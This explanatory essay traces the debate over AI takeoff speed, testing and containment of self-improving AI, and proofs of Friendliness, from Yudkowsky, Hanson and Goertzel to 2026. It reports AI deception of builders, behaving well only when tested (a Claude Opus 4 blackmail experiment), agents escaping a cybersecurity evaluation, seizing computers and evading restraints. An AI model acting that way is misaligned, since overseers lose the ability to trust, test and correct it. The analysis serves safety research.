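In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from December 2008, Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If each improvement leads, on average, to half of another, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds 2. If each leads to 0.9 of another, the total approaches 10. If each leads to more than one other, the gains keep growing until they run into some physical limit.

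Adding more uranium can push a pile past this point, and Yudkowsky thought more computers could do the same for an AI. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly secured computers across the internet, or rents them legally. Even if 10,000 times the computing power makes it only ten times faster, the fifty years shrink to five. Every later improvement also benefits from the extra hardware. He wrote that human ancestors took around five million years to evolve brains five times as large, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

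He concluded that an AI improving itself should either stall or "go FOOM", because a gentle rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One commenter called this a false dichotomy, since the m in the equation can be any number. The same equation describes an AI whose ability grows 5% a year, doubling in about fourteen years, and one whose ability grows 5% an hour, doubling in about fourteen hours. Both men were partly right. A real threshold separates a process that dies out from one that sustains itself, but crossing it doesn't determine how long each round of improvement will take.

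A commenter named Phil asked how Yudkowsky could say that a takeoff might take a day but probably not six months, when he had admitted that nobody could calculate its course. Yudkowsky answered that the speeds people can follow are a tiny part of the possible speeds, much as livable temperatures are rare in a universe of cold vacuum and hot stars. Phil replied that people would do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and that the AI would rely on human industry for parts even after that. This is a good reply, because a process that people start and supply is much more likely to run at human speed, at least in its early stages, than one picked from all possible processes.

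Others doubted that an AI would have enough room to improve. *Why AI May Not Foom*, a later LessWrong post, points out that a program that is already 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. Programmers also find that choosing the right general method brings the largest gains, and that later tinkering brings less and less. Yudkowsky accepted that limits exist but saw no reason for them to lie near human ability. He argued that natural selection had kept improving the brains of human ancestors without any obvious sign of slowing down, though he conceded that the comparison might not apply to machines at all.

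A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* raised the objection that now looks most prescient. He expected a working AI's code to be small and already well optimized, and its "mind" to be mostly a vast number of learned values and connections. The AI might be no better at reorganizing those than people are at rewiring their own brains. Modern language models are built roughly like this. Such an AI could still improve on itself by designing and training a successor, but training takes time and a great deal of hardware, so this is harder to imagine happening unnoticed over a weekend than a program rewriting its own code.

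### A week, two years and a century

Yudkowsky thought a week seemed short only from a human point of view. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he measured time in serial operations, the steps a processor takes one after another. A 2 GHz processor runs two billion cycles a second, so at one operation per cycle, his figures are right to the nearest power of ten.

| Length of time | Seconds | Serial operations at 2 GHz | Yudkowsky's figure |
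|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 604,800 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Two years | 6.3 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 10^17 |
| A century | 3.2 × 10^9 | 6.3 × 10^18 | 10^19 |

Neurons, he noted, fire at best about 100 times a second. The processor therefore takes 20 million steps for each step a neuron takes, so a week for the processor corresponds to about 380,000 years for the neuron. On that scale, the idea that an AI might redesign itself in a week seems less absurd.

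But the calculation gives only the number of steps available, and nobody knew how many self-improvement would need. The steps are also very unequal, since a processor may only add two numbers in one step, while a brain has billions of neurons working at the same time. If a program needs 20 million steps to do what a brain does in one, it thinks at human speed. A fast processor also doesn't help an AI while it waits for a factory to make a chip or for an experiment to finish. Yudkowsky also remarked that a week contains 10^49 Planck intervals, an extremely small unit of time from physics, which mostly shows that a large count proves little by itself.

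In the same list of positions, he states that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years rather than a week. This is a considerable concession, because during the debate he had defined "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*).

In the comments, Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible halfway through a two-year takeoff, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that a project could keep a secret for two years. Somebody then asked what the project would do when an insider threatened to go public unless the others changed the AI's goals. Others thought secrecy was manageable, citing Apple, hedge funds and Google's source code.

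Secrecy would keep outsiders from intervening, but the project's own engineers would have two years to watch the AI, question it, compare its versions and switch it off. A two-year takeoff would leave no chance of correction only if the AI deceived its builders, or if they saw the warning signs and carried on. Either could happen, but the fault would then be fatal because of the deception or the ignored warnings rather than the speed of the takeoff.

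### One project or a whole economy

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to build tools that help it build better tools, keep the best ones to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan could work, and why anyone should find it more plausible when a small team of AIs carries it out.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create tools that would rapidly improve one another. He understood what such tools would look like long before most people did, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as big ideas, and that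 these small insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He didn't think Engelbart had missed some vital idea.

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. They helped people work but didn't change their brains, so the improvements fed back only weakly into the process that produced them. He thought Hanson's economic models had a similar gap, because they treated AIs as sealed boxes that behave like humans but cost less. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, yet four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. Similarly, ten thousand researchers can't do in a year what a hundred could do in a century. If bigger or faster minds can do things that no number of ordinary ones can, a model based on adding more workers won't account for this.

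Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of relying on "unvetted abstractions", concepts that nobody had tried out on real problems. In *Foom Debate, Again*, a later restatement, Hanson wanted to start from the categories economists had found useful in decades of studying what makes large economies grow. He argued that dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, but the overall growth rate has jumped only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains were shared more equally each time. The ability of AIs to redesign their own minds would be one more new factor, and most new factors don't cause a jump.

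Hanson had only three cases, and he called the evidence useful but weak. Yudkowsky had only two precedents, the beginning of natural selection and the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson also had the advantage of defending a less specific claim. The evidence that AI could speed up growth enormously was fairly good even in 2008, but Yudkowsky also had to show that one project would get nearly all of the gain before anyone else could catch up.

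Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what would decide this. Hanson listed factors that make the winner of a technological race more or less dominant. A leader pulls further ahead when success depends on a few crucial choices. Rivals stay closer when information leaks out, when they use shared standards, or when each needs parts that the others make. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added a few factors, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input for further improvement. He later considered how much of AI came down to large insights and how much was "unavoidable nitty-gritty", and he leaned towards large insights. Language models fit Hanson's picture better on this point, because they learned from enormous amounts of human writing and several rival companies make them.

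Hanson also expected rapid change. The world economy was doubling about every sixteen years, and he guessed that after the next jump in growth it might double every week to every month. An economy that doubles monthly is 4,096 times as large after a year. Even in his scenario, people would have very little time, by the standards of any government or court, to think about a mistake.

In Hanson's scenario, mistakes could still be corrected because no single AI would be in charge. If one AI had bad values, others could oppose it. Hanson also expected AIs to preserve the laws and institutions that kept the peace among themselves, which would protect people too. Yudkowsky thought AIs that didn't care about people would find it trivially easy to agree to exclude them from those protections. Hanson replied that it is far from easy to exterminate one group while leaving everyone else's protections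 intact. His reply is reasonable if the AIs still need those institutions, but less reassuring if they can build new ones without human members.

The economist Bryan Caplan sided with Hanson in a blog exchange in March 2016 and saw no reason to find a very rapid rise plausible. Yudkowsky replied that he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still continuing two years after the arrival of an AGI that could pass for human in any test of ability that fits into an hour's conversation. This is one of the few predictions in the dispute that could be proved wrong, though people would first have to agree that some AI had passed.

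Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations, which are copies of human brains running on computers. His version of a gradual takeoff seems less relevant now because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for a gradual takeoff with a 2018 post that revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

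### How much warning people would get

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to put the case for an intelligence explosion into a form that critics could attack one premise at a time. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument, which assumes that nothing gets in the way, runs as follows:

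1. People will build AI before long.
2. AI+ will follow soon after the first AI.
3. AI++ will follow soon after the first AI+.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

He supports the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. The third premise extends I. J. Good's argument. If people can design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can design something better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

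Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to Yudkowsky in 1996. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AIs running on them take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ...) add up to four years, by which point the speed would in theory be infinite. Physical limits would stop the increase at some point, though perhaps far above human speed.

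Chalmers's argument is much more cautious than the one Hanson attacked. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades, although he thinks years would not be unreasonable. A reader can therefore accept all his premises and still expect people to live for thirty years with machines only slightly more intelligent than they are.

Chalmers's assumption that nothing gets in the way also leaves room for correction. He calls the possible obstacles "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research. If an early AI did something alarming and governments shut down all further work, his conclusion would still hold, because it only covers what would happen without such a decision. The strong claim requires an intelligence explosion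 that people can't interrupt, and Chalmers doesn't argue for that in these premises.

Goertzel also thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a clever human. He expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual, so builders would spend a long time with systems less capable than themselves, and everyone could watch those systems improve.

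In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected the main jump to come when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject, although he thought a cascade might begin at a more primitive level. One commenter pointed out that waiting for such a machine might give people years or decades of warning. Yudkowsky could answer that the warning would be useless if nobody knew how to use it. He also thought a project might go unnoticed while its AI was weak, whereas Goertzel expected the approach to human level to be obvious.

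A gradual approach helps only if lessons from weak systems still apply to strong ones. Hanson asked whether an AI's creators could slow its growth as it neared human level and see what it wanted. That would be an excellent time to check if the AI wants the same things before and after reaching that level. But an AI may please its programmers only because it is too weak to get what it wants otherwise, and then its behaviour would be misleading.

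### Testing a machine that might take off

In the LessWrong thread on Goertzel's essay, programmers debated whether anyone could safely test an AGI. Those who were worried argued that untested code nearly always has bugs, including in the parts meant to keep people alive.

One sceptic asked why the machine couldn't repair its own bugs, since programming tools already found and fixed some. Another commenter asked how anybody would repair the bugs in its ability to repair bugs. A worse difficulty was that an AI with a fault in its goals wouldn't regard it as a fault. The commenter recalled a science-fiction story narrated by an intelligent spaceship, whose creator has said that the aim is to reach the stars. The ship takes this literally, so when it notices that he has set a course for a planet, it treats the course as a mistake and corrects it.

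If the AI can't be trusted to find such a fault, people have to find it, most obviously by running the program and watching what it does. The worried side claimed that a test run might itself be the disaster. One of them accepted that builders could safely test separate components, but argued that a program complete enough to show how the whole AI behaves might also be complete enough to start improving itself, even in a test environment. The sceptic found this crazy, and asked whether these people were actual programmers and how releasing an untested program could be safer than testing it. The worried side replied that nobody should release an untested program either, and that the builders should first check the design against a theory of Friendliness.

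This reply is consistent, but it assumes that the first complete version might be able to take off. If Goertzel was right about the gradual path, the early versions would be far too weak to do so, and builders could run them thousands of times and learn from each failure. The worried side could respond that nobody knows in advance which version will be the first dangerous one. That uncertainty is a good reason to increase precautions as the system becomes more capable, but a poor reason never to run any version.

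The sceptics proposed two such precautions. One was a test harness, an environment that restrains the program while people study it. The commenter who suggested it thought it was a fallacy to assume that people could build an intelligent machine but not a harness to hold it. He expected others to bring up Yudkowsky's AI-box role-plays, but saw no reason to give a single person the key and let them chat with the machine.

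The other proposal was a "controlled ascent". One participant suggested that the AI could design an improved version of itself but hand the code to the researchers instead of running it. He called this keeping the loop open, and he applied it to hardware too, so the AI would not control electronics factories. He was fairly confident that closing the loop would add little speed until the AI was well beyond the smartest humans. He therefore thought that a careful project with a lead of about a year could stay ahead of a reckless one, and that it would be safer than a project that refused to build any AGI until it had a proof.

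Someone asked how he would stop the AI from closing the loop itself through a security hole. He had also assumed that the careful project would be in the lead, which is harder to count on when projects compete. A project in a race can't take as long as it likes to check each new version's values. Another commenter thought the danger was greatest at both extremes of rigour, because too little ensures disaster and too much ensures that a less rigorous project finishes first.

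Even a perfectly safe test can miss rare faults. If a system misbehaves in one situation out of a thousand, a tester who tries 3,000 situations at random has about a 95% chance of seeing it happen. For the same chance of catching a fault that appears once in a billion situations, the tester needs about three billion trials. Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose values would survive a billion consecutive changes to its own code. If each change has a one-in-a-billion chance of spoiling those values, the chance that at least one will do so is about 63%. Testing can't easily establish that errors are that rare, which explains much of his interest in proof.

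The calculation assumes that nobody notices and repairs the damage along the way. Programmers normally do, but they rely on being able to restore an earlier state, and the world has no backup. A commenter on Caplan's post recalled fixing bugs that had corrupted files, hard drives and firmware, and said he always had to begin, in some sense, by turning the thing off and on again and restoring a backup.

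The tester also has to assume that the test situations resemble later ones. This is only a practical difficulty for most software, but if a system can tell when it is being tested, three billion good results may show only that it behaves well in tests.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures need some caution because the company used its own models to produce them. The same month, OpenAI said it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that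 lasted four to eight hours.

Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. In the uranium pile analogy, each improvement still leads to less than one further improvement unless people add more effort. This supports Goertzel and Hanson on how things would begin. AI has improved in public over several years, at several companies at once, and researchers have had many chances to study its faults before any takeoff.

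Yudkowsky's side can reply that he always expected self-improvement to be slow before the threshold. A nuclear pile in which each fission causes 0.95 further fissions on average looks calm, and a small addition can make the chain reaction grow. A rise from under 1% to 26% in about six months also suggests rapid change, even if the exact figures are off. But the present evidence can't show how near the threshold is, or whether the takeoff after it would last days or decades.

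The evidence on testing is less reassuring than the evidence on speed. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved much better in runs where it said it was being tested. A company that relies on such tests may therefore underestimate how badly the model will behave in use. This is a mild form of what the worried side feared, though researchers could discover it because the model wrote down whether it thought it was being tested.

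Restraint also failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company's systems. OpenAI did not work out until about a week later that its own agents were probably responsible. The commenter who trusted in test harnesses had underestimated how hard they are to build. The agents were far from superintelligent and still got out, but being far from superintelligent also meant that people could still contain them, investigate what had happened and strengthen the controls.

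## What a proof of Friendliness would be, and whether one is possible

Since testing can't rule out very rare faults, Yudkowsky wanted a proof. By 2010 people on both sides were arguing about "provably Friendly" AI, but they didn't all have the same proof in mind. It could be a proof of any of these statements:

- The AI's actions will have good results in the world.
- The AI will pursue the goal its designers gave it.
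- The AI will still pursue that goal after rewriting its own code.

Suppose a hospital's AI has the goal of getting the right drug to each patient. It could pursue this goal faithfully and still poison someone because a factory had mislabelled a bottle. It could also work well for a year and then replace itself with a faster version whose only goal is to get drugs out of the pharmacy quickly. A proof that an AI keeps its goal doesn't show that the goal is good, since the same proof might work for an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

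### What the institute asked for

Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) briefly summarised the institute's position in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that nobody can guarantee how an agent's interaction with its environment will turn out, but that it may be possible to guarantee what the agent is trying to do, given what it knows. Their example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone reading its code could not have known that it would win, but could have confirmed that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.

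They thought strong guarantees might be possible because a computer chip, unlike the outside world, is almost perfectly deterministic. They also thought the AI could survive a failed plan, learn from it and try again. They considered a failed rewrite of its own code more serious, because the AI might have to make a million changes in a row without a single catastrophic one.

Yudkowsky had already explained to Goertzel in March 2010 what he would try to prove, in a comment that Goertzel copied onto his blog page *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010). He would try to prove that the AI will maximize a certain goal function given its beliefs, and that it will preserve this whole property as it modifies itself. He added that this "isn't proof of a physically good outcome". Goertzel called such a system "internally Friendly", as opposed to "physically Friendly", and was interested in it mainly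 as a step towards a physically Friendly one.

Others demanded more, including the commenter who wanted Goertzel to be completely sure that his AGI was safe. In his October essay, Goertzel described the institute's requirement as "provably non-dangerous AGI" and complained that people rarely explained what "provably" meant. He guessed that it meant safety that follows from mathematical arguments plus assumptions that some responsible party considers reasonable, and wondered whether that party would be most of the world's scientists or the institute itself. "Non-dangerous" was a bit unfair to Yudkowsky, who had told Goertzel seven months earlier that the proof would not cover results, but it was a fair enough description of what Goertzel's commenters demanded.

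Some supporters wanted a proof but didn't insist on one. Michael Wilson, an AI developer who defended the idea on the AGI list, thought probabilistic methods were likely to let an AI's goals drift from what people want. He said a builder who had to use them could reduce that risk, but that provable Friendliness was "better if it's available". Even with a proof, he would have added many layers of redundancy.

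### Why an AI's values might freeze

Like the car-painting AI, an AI that judges changes to its code by its current goal has a reason to protect that goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues compare it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people.

An AI that rewrites itself can keep its goal only if it can predict how each change will affect that goal, and an early AI may be bad at this. In Yudkowsky's default case, the AI's values drift until it can guarantee the effects of its own rewrites, and then they become fixed, along with any mistakes. The designers need the guarantee to hold from the first rewrite onward.

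Freezing an AI's values is a problem even if they seem good at the time. The 2010 paper remarks that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But most random changes to an AI's values would make them worse. The institute therefore wanted an AI to have a fixed method for improving its values, rather than a fixed list of values.

### A billion changes in a row

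In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee covering a billion self-modifications. If each modification has probability p of spoiling the goal, independently of the others, the probability that the goal survives n modifications is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small.

If each change carries a one-in-a-billion risk of losing the goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving a billion changes. To be 99% sure of keeping it, the builders need the number of changes times the risk per change to be about 0.01, so the risk per change must be about one in a hundred billion.

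| Chance that one change spoils the goal | Goal survives a million changes | Goal survives a billion changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 37% | practically 0% |
| 10^-9 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 10^-11 | 99.999% | 99% |

Neither the institute's figure of a million nor Yudkowsky's figure of a billion came from a calculation, and using one instead of the other changes the required reliability by a factor of a thousand.

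Assuming that the errors are independent may overstate the risk. The same AI would probably check every change in the same way, so its errors would tend to occur together. Suppose there's a 5% chance that the theory behind its checks is wrong, in which case it soon loses its goal, and that otherwise the checks never fail. The goal then has about a 95% chance of surviving, whether the AI makes a thousand changes or a billion. A proof has this advantage because, if the theorem and its assumptions are true, they are true for every change they cover, so the builders risk a mistake once instead of a billion times.

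The risk of an error can also differ from one change to the next. If the first change carries a 1% risk, and each later one carries half the risk of the one before because the AI gets better at checking, the total risk never exceeds 2%. If the code gets harder to check faster than the AI gets better at checking it, the risk rises with each change. Nobody had evidence about which would happen.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

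In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) as the AI's goal. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together". It would act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

In the easiest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the AI knows that the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he must stop Steve from hurting people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he had outgrown it, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as Fred's volition.

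Goertzel retold the story as one about marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie and says it's because she is clever and sexy, but the AI discovers that she reminds him of his mother. Fred disapproves of marrying for sex appeal and hopes to become a being of pure energy who feels no lust. By the same reasoning, marrying Susie isn't part of his volition either. Goertzel thought most people would be extremely wary of a machine that overruled them like this.

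Goertzel also had a more technical objection. Fred could develop into many different people, depending on what happens to him, and an AI that averages over them must choose a type of average. That choice might determine whether the AI approves or forbids the wedding. He had seen something similar in experiments with a reasoning program. When he repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs one belief at a time, the result was sometimes very different from the original set, even though there was a consistent set similar to the original.

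His alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, leaves out most of the extrapolation. The AI looks for a set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, compact, supported by evidence and, on average, similar to what people already hold. He thought programmers could build a simple prototype right away, but admitted that it came with no guarantee and would probably keep more of humanity's bad side than CEV would.

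Hanson objected to CEV on political grounds. In the comments on Yudkowsky's list of positions, he wrote that Yudkowsky would still have chosen the goal, however abstract it was, and that many people would see an attempt to put them under its control as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that sharing a pie equally is fairer than taking all of it, even if the person who shares it values fairness.

Yudkowsky called the CEV document obsolete almost as soon as he had written it. In its introduction, he wrote half-jokingly that the information was current as of May 2004 and shouldn't become badly outdated until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He didn't explain in detail what was wrong with the document, and he was still referring readers to it in 2008. He probably considered the theory unfinished but kept the aim. One frustrated commenter saw no progress since 2004. Arbital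 later described CEV as too complicated for anybody's first advanced AI.

### Goertzel's GOLEM

Goertzel tried to design a provably stable AGI himself. When he described the problem to a Chinese friend, she told him that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and nags it about its original goals. His design, which he renamed GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture), works roughly like this:

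1. A searcher proposes new programs for running the AGI.
2. A predictor estimates which futures each program would lead to.
3. A goal evaluator, the "parent", scores those futures.
4. A fixed metaprogram installs the program with the best expected score.

A fixed tester also compares predictors with recorded history, so that the AGI can replace an inaccurate one. The AGI's goal includes keeping this whole arrangement. Goertzel thought he could probably prove that the AGI would preserve it while pursuing its goal, provided the evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware.

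Mike Tintner objected on a mailing list that an AGI with fixed goals is a contradiction, because a real mind can change from religion to atheism or from selfishness to altruism. Goertzel asked him to imagine a man whose only aim is to do what an alien god on a mountain wants. If the god told him to invent things, cure suffering and make art, Goertzel argued, the man could be as creative as anyone.

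Abram Demski, another participant, asked whether the evaluator could be a narrow AI, since it has to judge complicated futures and may need improvement too. A second AGI that improved it would then need its own evaluator. Goertzel accepted that this chain had to end somewhere, perhaps with a person or some hard-wired code. He had sketched some proofs by hand but thought the theorems too weak to be worth typing up.

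By October he considered GOLEM closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public, but far too wasteful to build. Its predictor would need an enormous amount of computing to estimate how every candidate program would affect the world.

### Physics, efficiency and the meaning of safety

In the same essay, Goertzel argued that any proof about a real machine depends on physics, and physicists revise their theories. He added that no theorem rules out aliens waiting to eat us as soon as we reach an IQ of 333. Yudkowsky's version of the proof mostly avoids this objection because it only concerns what happens inside the computer. But the computer is also a physical object, so the proof still relies on physics. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change data in parts of a memory chip it had no access to by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows.

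Goertzel also strongly suspected that an AGI efficient enough to run on realistic hardware would be fundamentally unpredictable. The Deep Blue example partly answers this, since a person who can't predict a program's moves may still be able to prove what its goal is. But Deep Blue's code explicitly defined winning, and neither brains nor language models have such code. If efficient minds generally lack it, a proof would have no definition of the goal to start from. Modern AI has so far developed in the direction Goertzel expected.

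His most serious objection is that nobody knows how to state "safety" or "Friendliness" precisely enough for a theorem. The institute's 2010 paper suggests that an AI might learn human values by observing people, asking questions and scanning brains. Somebody would then have to prove that the AI learns the right thing, which is the problem Yudkowsky and Hibbard had argued about. Goertzel thought that preserving a formally defined goal was probably not that hard if the AI could modify only certain parts of itself. He expected it to be much harder to build an evaluator that could update the goal as the world changed while keeping its original spirit.

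A commenter in the LessWrong thread on Goertzel's essay doubted that a complete proof was feasible, since nobody had managed one for anything nearly so complex. He also thought the proof would be as likely to contain bugs as the program, but he still wanted researchers to work in that direction. In 2009 a team in Sydney had completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. The code was about 8,700 lines long, and the proof was about 200,000. A computer checked every step, which rules out most bugs in the proof. It couldn't check whether the specification was what people wanted, which is much easier to judge for an operating system than for an AGI.

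Goertzel gave up on certainty but stayed interested in guarantees. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) considered a guarantee unlikely and looked for ways to improve the odds. His *Metagoals Endowing* (2024) considers designers who want "at least probabilistic" guarantees that an AGI's top-level goals will stay stable as it rebuilds itself.

### Legg's argument from unprovability

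In 2006 Shane Legg argued on his blog that nobody could prove a powerful AI Friendly. Yudkowsky disputed this, in a debate that Hibbard called fascinating in *Open Source AI*. A commenter on the blog post *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* reconstructs the argument as saying that to prove an AI is both powerful and safe, you must prove that it is powerful, which is impossible because of limits like those Kurt Gödel found in mathematics. According to the post itself, Legg's argument didn't hold up.

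Legg did prove a related theorem about programs that predict sequences of digits. For any predictor, someone can write a program that runs the predictor and always outputs a different digit from the one it predicts. The predictor fails on the resulting sequence, and the program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. But the mathematician Gregory Chaitin had shown that every consistent set of axioms has a limit, and can't prove that any particular program is more complex than that. So although very powerful predictors exist, beyond a certain point nobody can prove that a given program is one of them.

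The commenter replied that a safety proof can assume that the AGI is powerful. Its conclusion would be "if this AGI is powerful, then it is safe", just as a programmer can prove that a chess program never deletes files without proving that it plays well. MIRI's researchers had proved something of this form about idealized agents that can read each other's code. They showed that two such agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other.

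Builders also need a proof only about the program they intend to run. No general method can decide how an arbitrary program will behave, but builders can design a program to be provable and discard any version they can't prove safe, which will sometimes mean discarding a safe one. Legg's argument therefore doesn't rule out a proof of Friendliness. The blog's author still saw a big gap between proofs about simple agents and proofs about a full AGI, though he later added a note that he had become more optimistic.

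### Whether anything less than a proof would help

One commenter on Goertzel's essay thought that anything short of a proof left almost no chance of survival. A reader of Mitchell Porter's LessWrong post *How to get that Friendly Singularity* said Yudkowsky had argued that the probability of failure for an AGI without Friendly AI was "very close to 1", a premise that could support this view. The reader concluded that trying to build a Friendly AI would add to the danger only if the attempt was more likely to fail than someone else was to build a careless AGI.

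Another commenter replied that a Friendly AI project would be one more project that could go wrong. Its AI might seem fine for many rounds of self-improvement and then turn unfriendly in the next. He wanted people to build limited tools that would help everyone's projects go well instead.

Engineers are usually content with less than proof. The commenter who reconstructed Legg's argument wasn't completely certain that his laptop wouldn't catch fire, but he was confident enough to type on it, and he thought similar confidence in an AGI would be impressive. The blog's author replied that engineers design bridges for perhaps 1.5 times the expected load. He doubted that such a margin would work for a superintelligence, because it might find a way to change its designers' restraints.

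That is a good reason to want stronger evidence for an AGI than for a bridge, but even a proof doesn't give certainty. Joshua Fox, who wrote *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* with Kaj Sotala, pointed out that the institute's future proof "may simply be wrong". Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Fox also expected any real AGI to differ greatly from the clean mathematics behind it, as usable versions of other idealized designs had done. A proof and other very good evidence would both give only a high probability of safety, so the commenter who saw almost no chance without a proof needed to show that no other evidence could be good enough.

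### MIRI's work on self-modifying agents

In 2010 the institute could already cite a theoretical design called the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will serve its goal better than continuing to search for alternatives. Its inventor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, showed that it makes the best possible improvements under certain assumptions, but nobody knew how to build a practical one.

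MIRI's researchers then ran into a problem that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Suppose an AI is about to hand over control to a successor that acts only after proving the action safe. The AI can't foresee all those actions, so it has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. If they use the same axioms, the AI must also trust that whatever its own axioms prove is true. But the logician Martin Löb proved that a system that can prove "if this system can prove X, then X is true" can already prove X. A system that could prove that statement for every X could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods.

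The AI can safely trust a successor with slightly weaker axioms, which can trust one with still weaker axioms, and so on. An AI that expected to rewrite itself a billion times would have to start with axioms a billion levels stronger than those of its final version.

Paul Christiano suggested using probabilities in place of certainty. A system can't know exactly what probabilities it assigns to its own statements, but its knowledge can be arbitrarily close to exact. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky describes how four people at a MIRI workshop ruled out one version of the idea after another, then found one that seemed to work the day after the workshop was supposed to end. This version eased the logical problem but didn't provide a design for a self-modifying AI. In 2016 MIRI's researchers published a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone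 has proved them, but it was far too slow for practical use.

In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said a project would have to work with a very high level of concern from the ground up. He never expected to hand such results to a careless project at the last minute. By 2020 MIRI's leaders thought the main research they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 they put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because they no longer expected anyone to solve the problem in time without a halt.

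### Guaranteed safe AI and safety cases

David Dalrymple and colleagues revived the idea of proof in a different form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose combining a mathematical model of how an AI's actions affect the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will have only those effects. The guarantee can be a limit on probability, such as less than a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout each year.

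This is a guarantee about outcomes, which the institute had said nobody could give. It holds only as far as the model of the world is accurate, so Goertzel's objections about physics and the meaning of safety apply to it directly. They matter less for a limited job such as running a power grid, because engineers can list most of the things that must not happen. The approach also doesn't require anyone to understand a neural network, because the network can propose a plan for the grid and a much simpler program can check the proof that the plan is safe.

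AI companies and government institutes have shown more interest in safety cases, which regulators have long required for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. For an AI, the argument might be that the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. The evidence could include test results, experts' attempts to break the safeguards, and perhaps a proof about one component.

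In a proof, the conclusion is true if the premises are true and every step is valid, and a computer can check the steps. The evidence in a safety case only makes the conclusion more or less probable, so someone has to judge whether it is probable enough, and that judgment can be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had been flying for thirty years.

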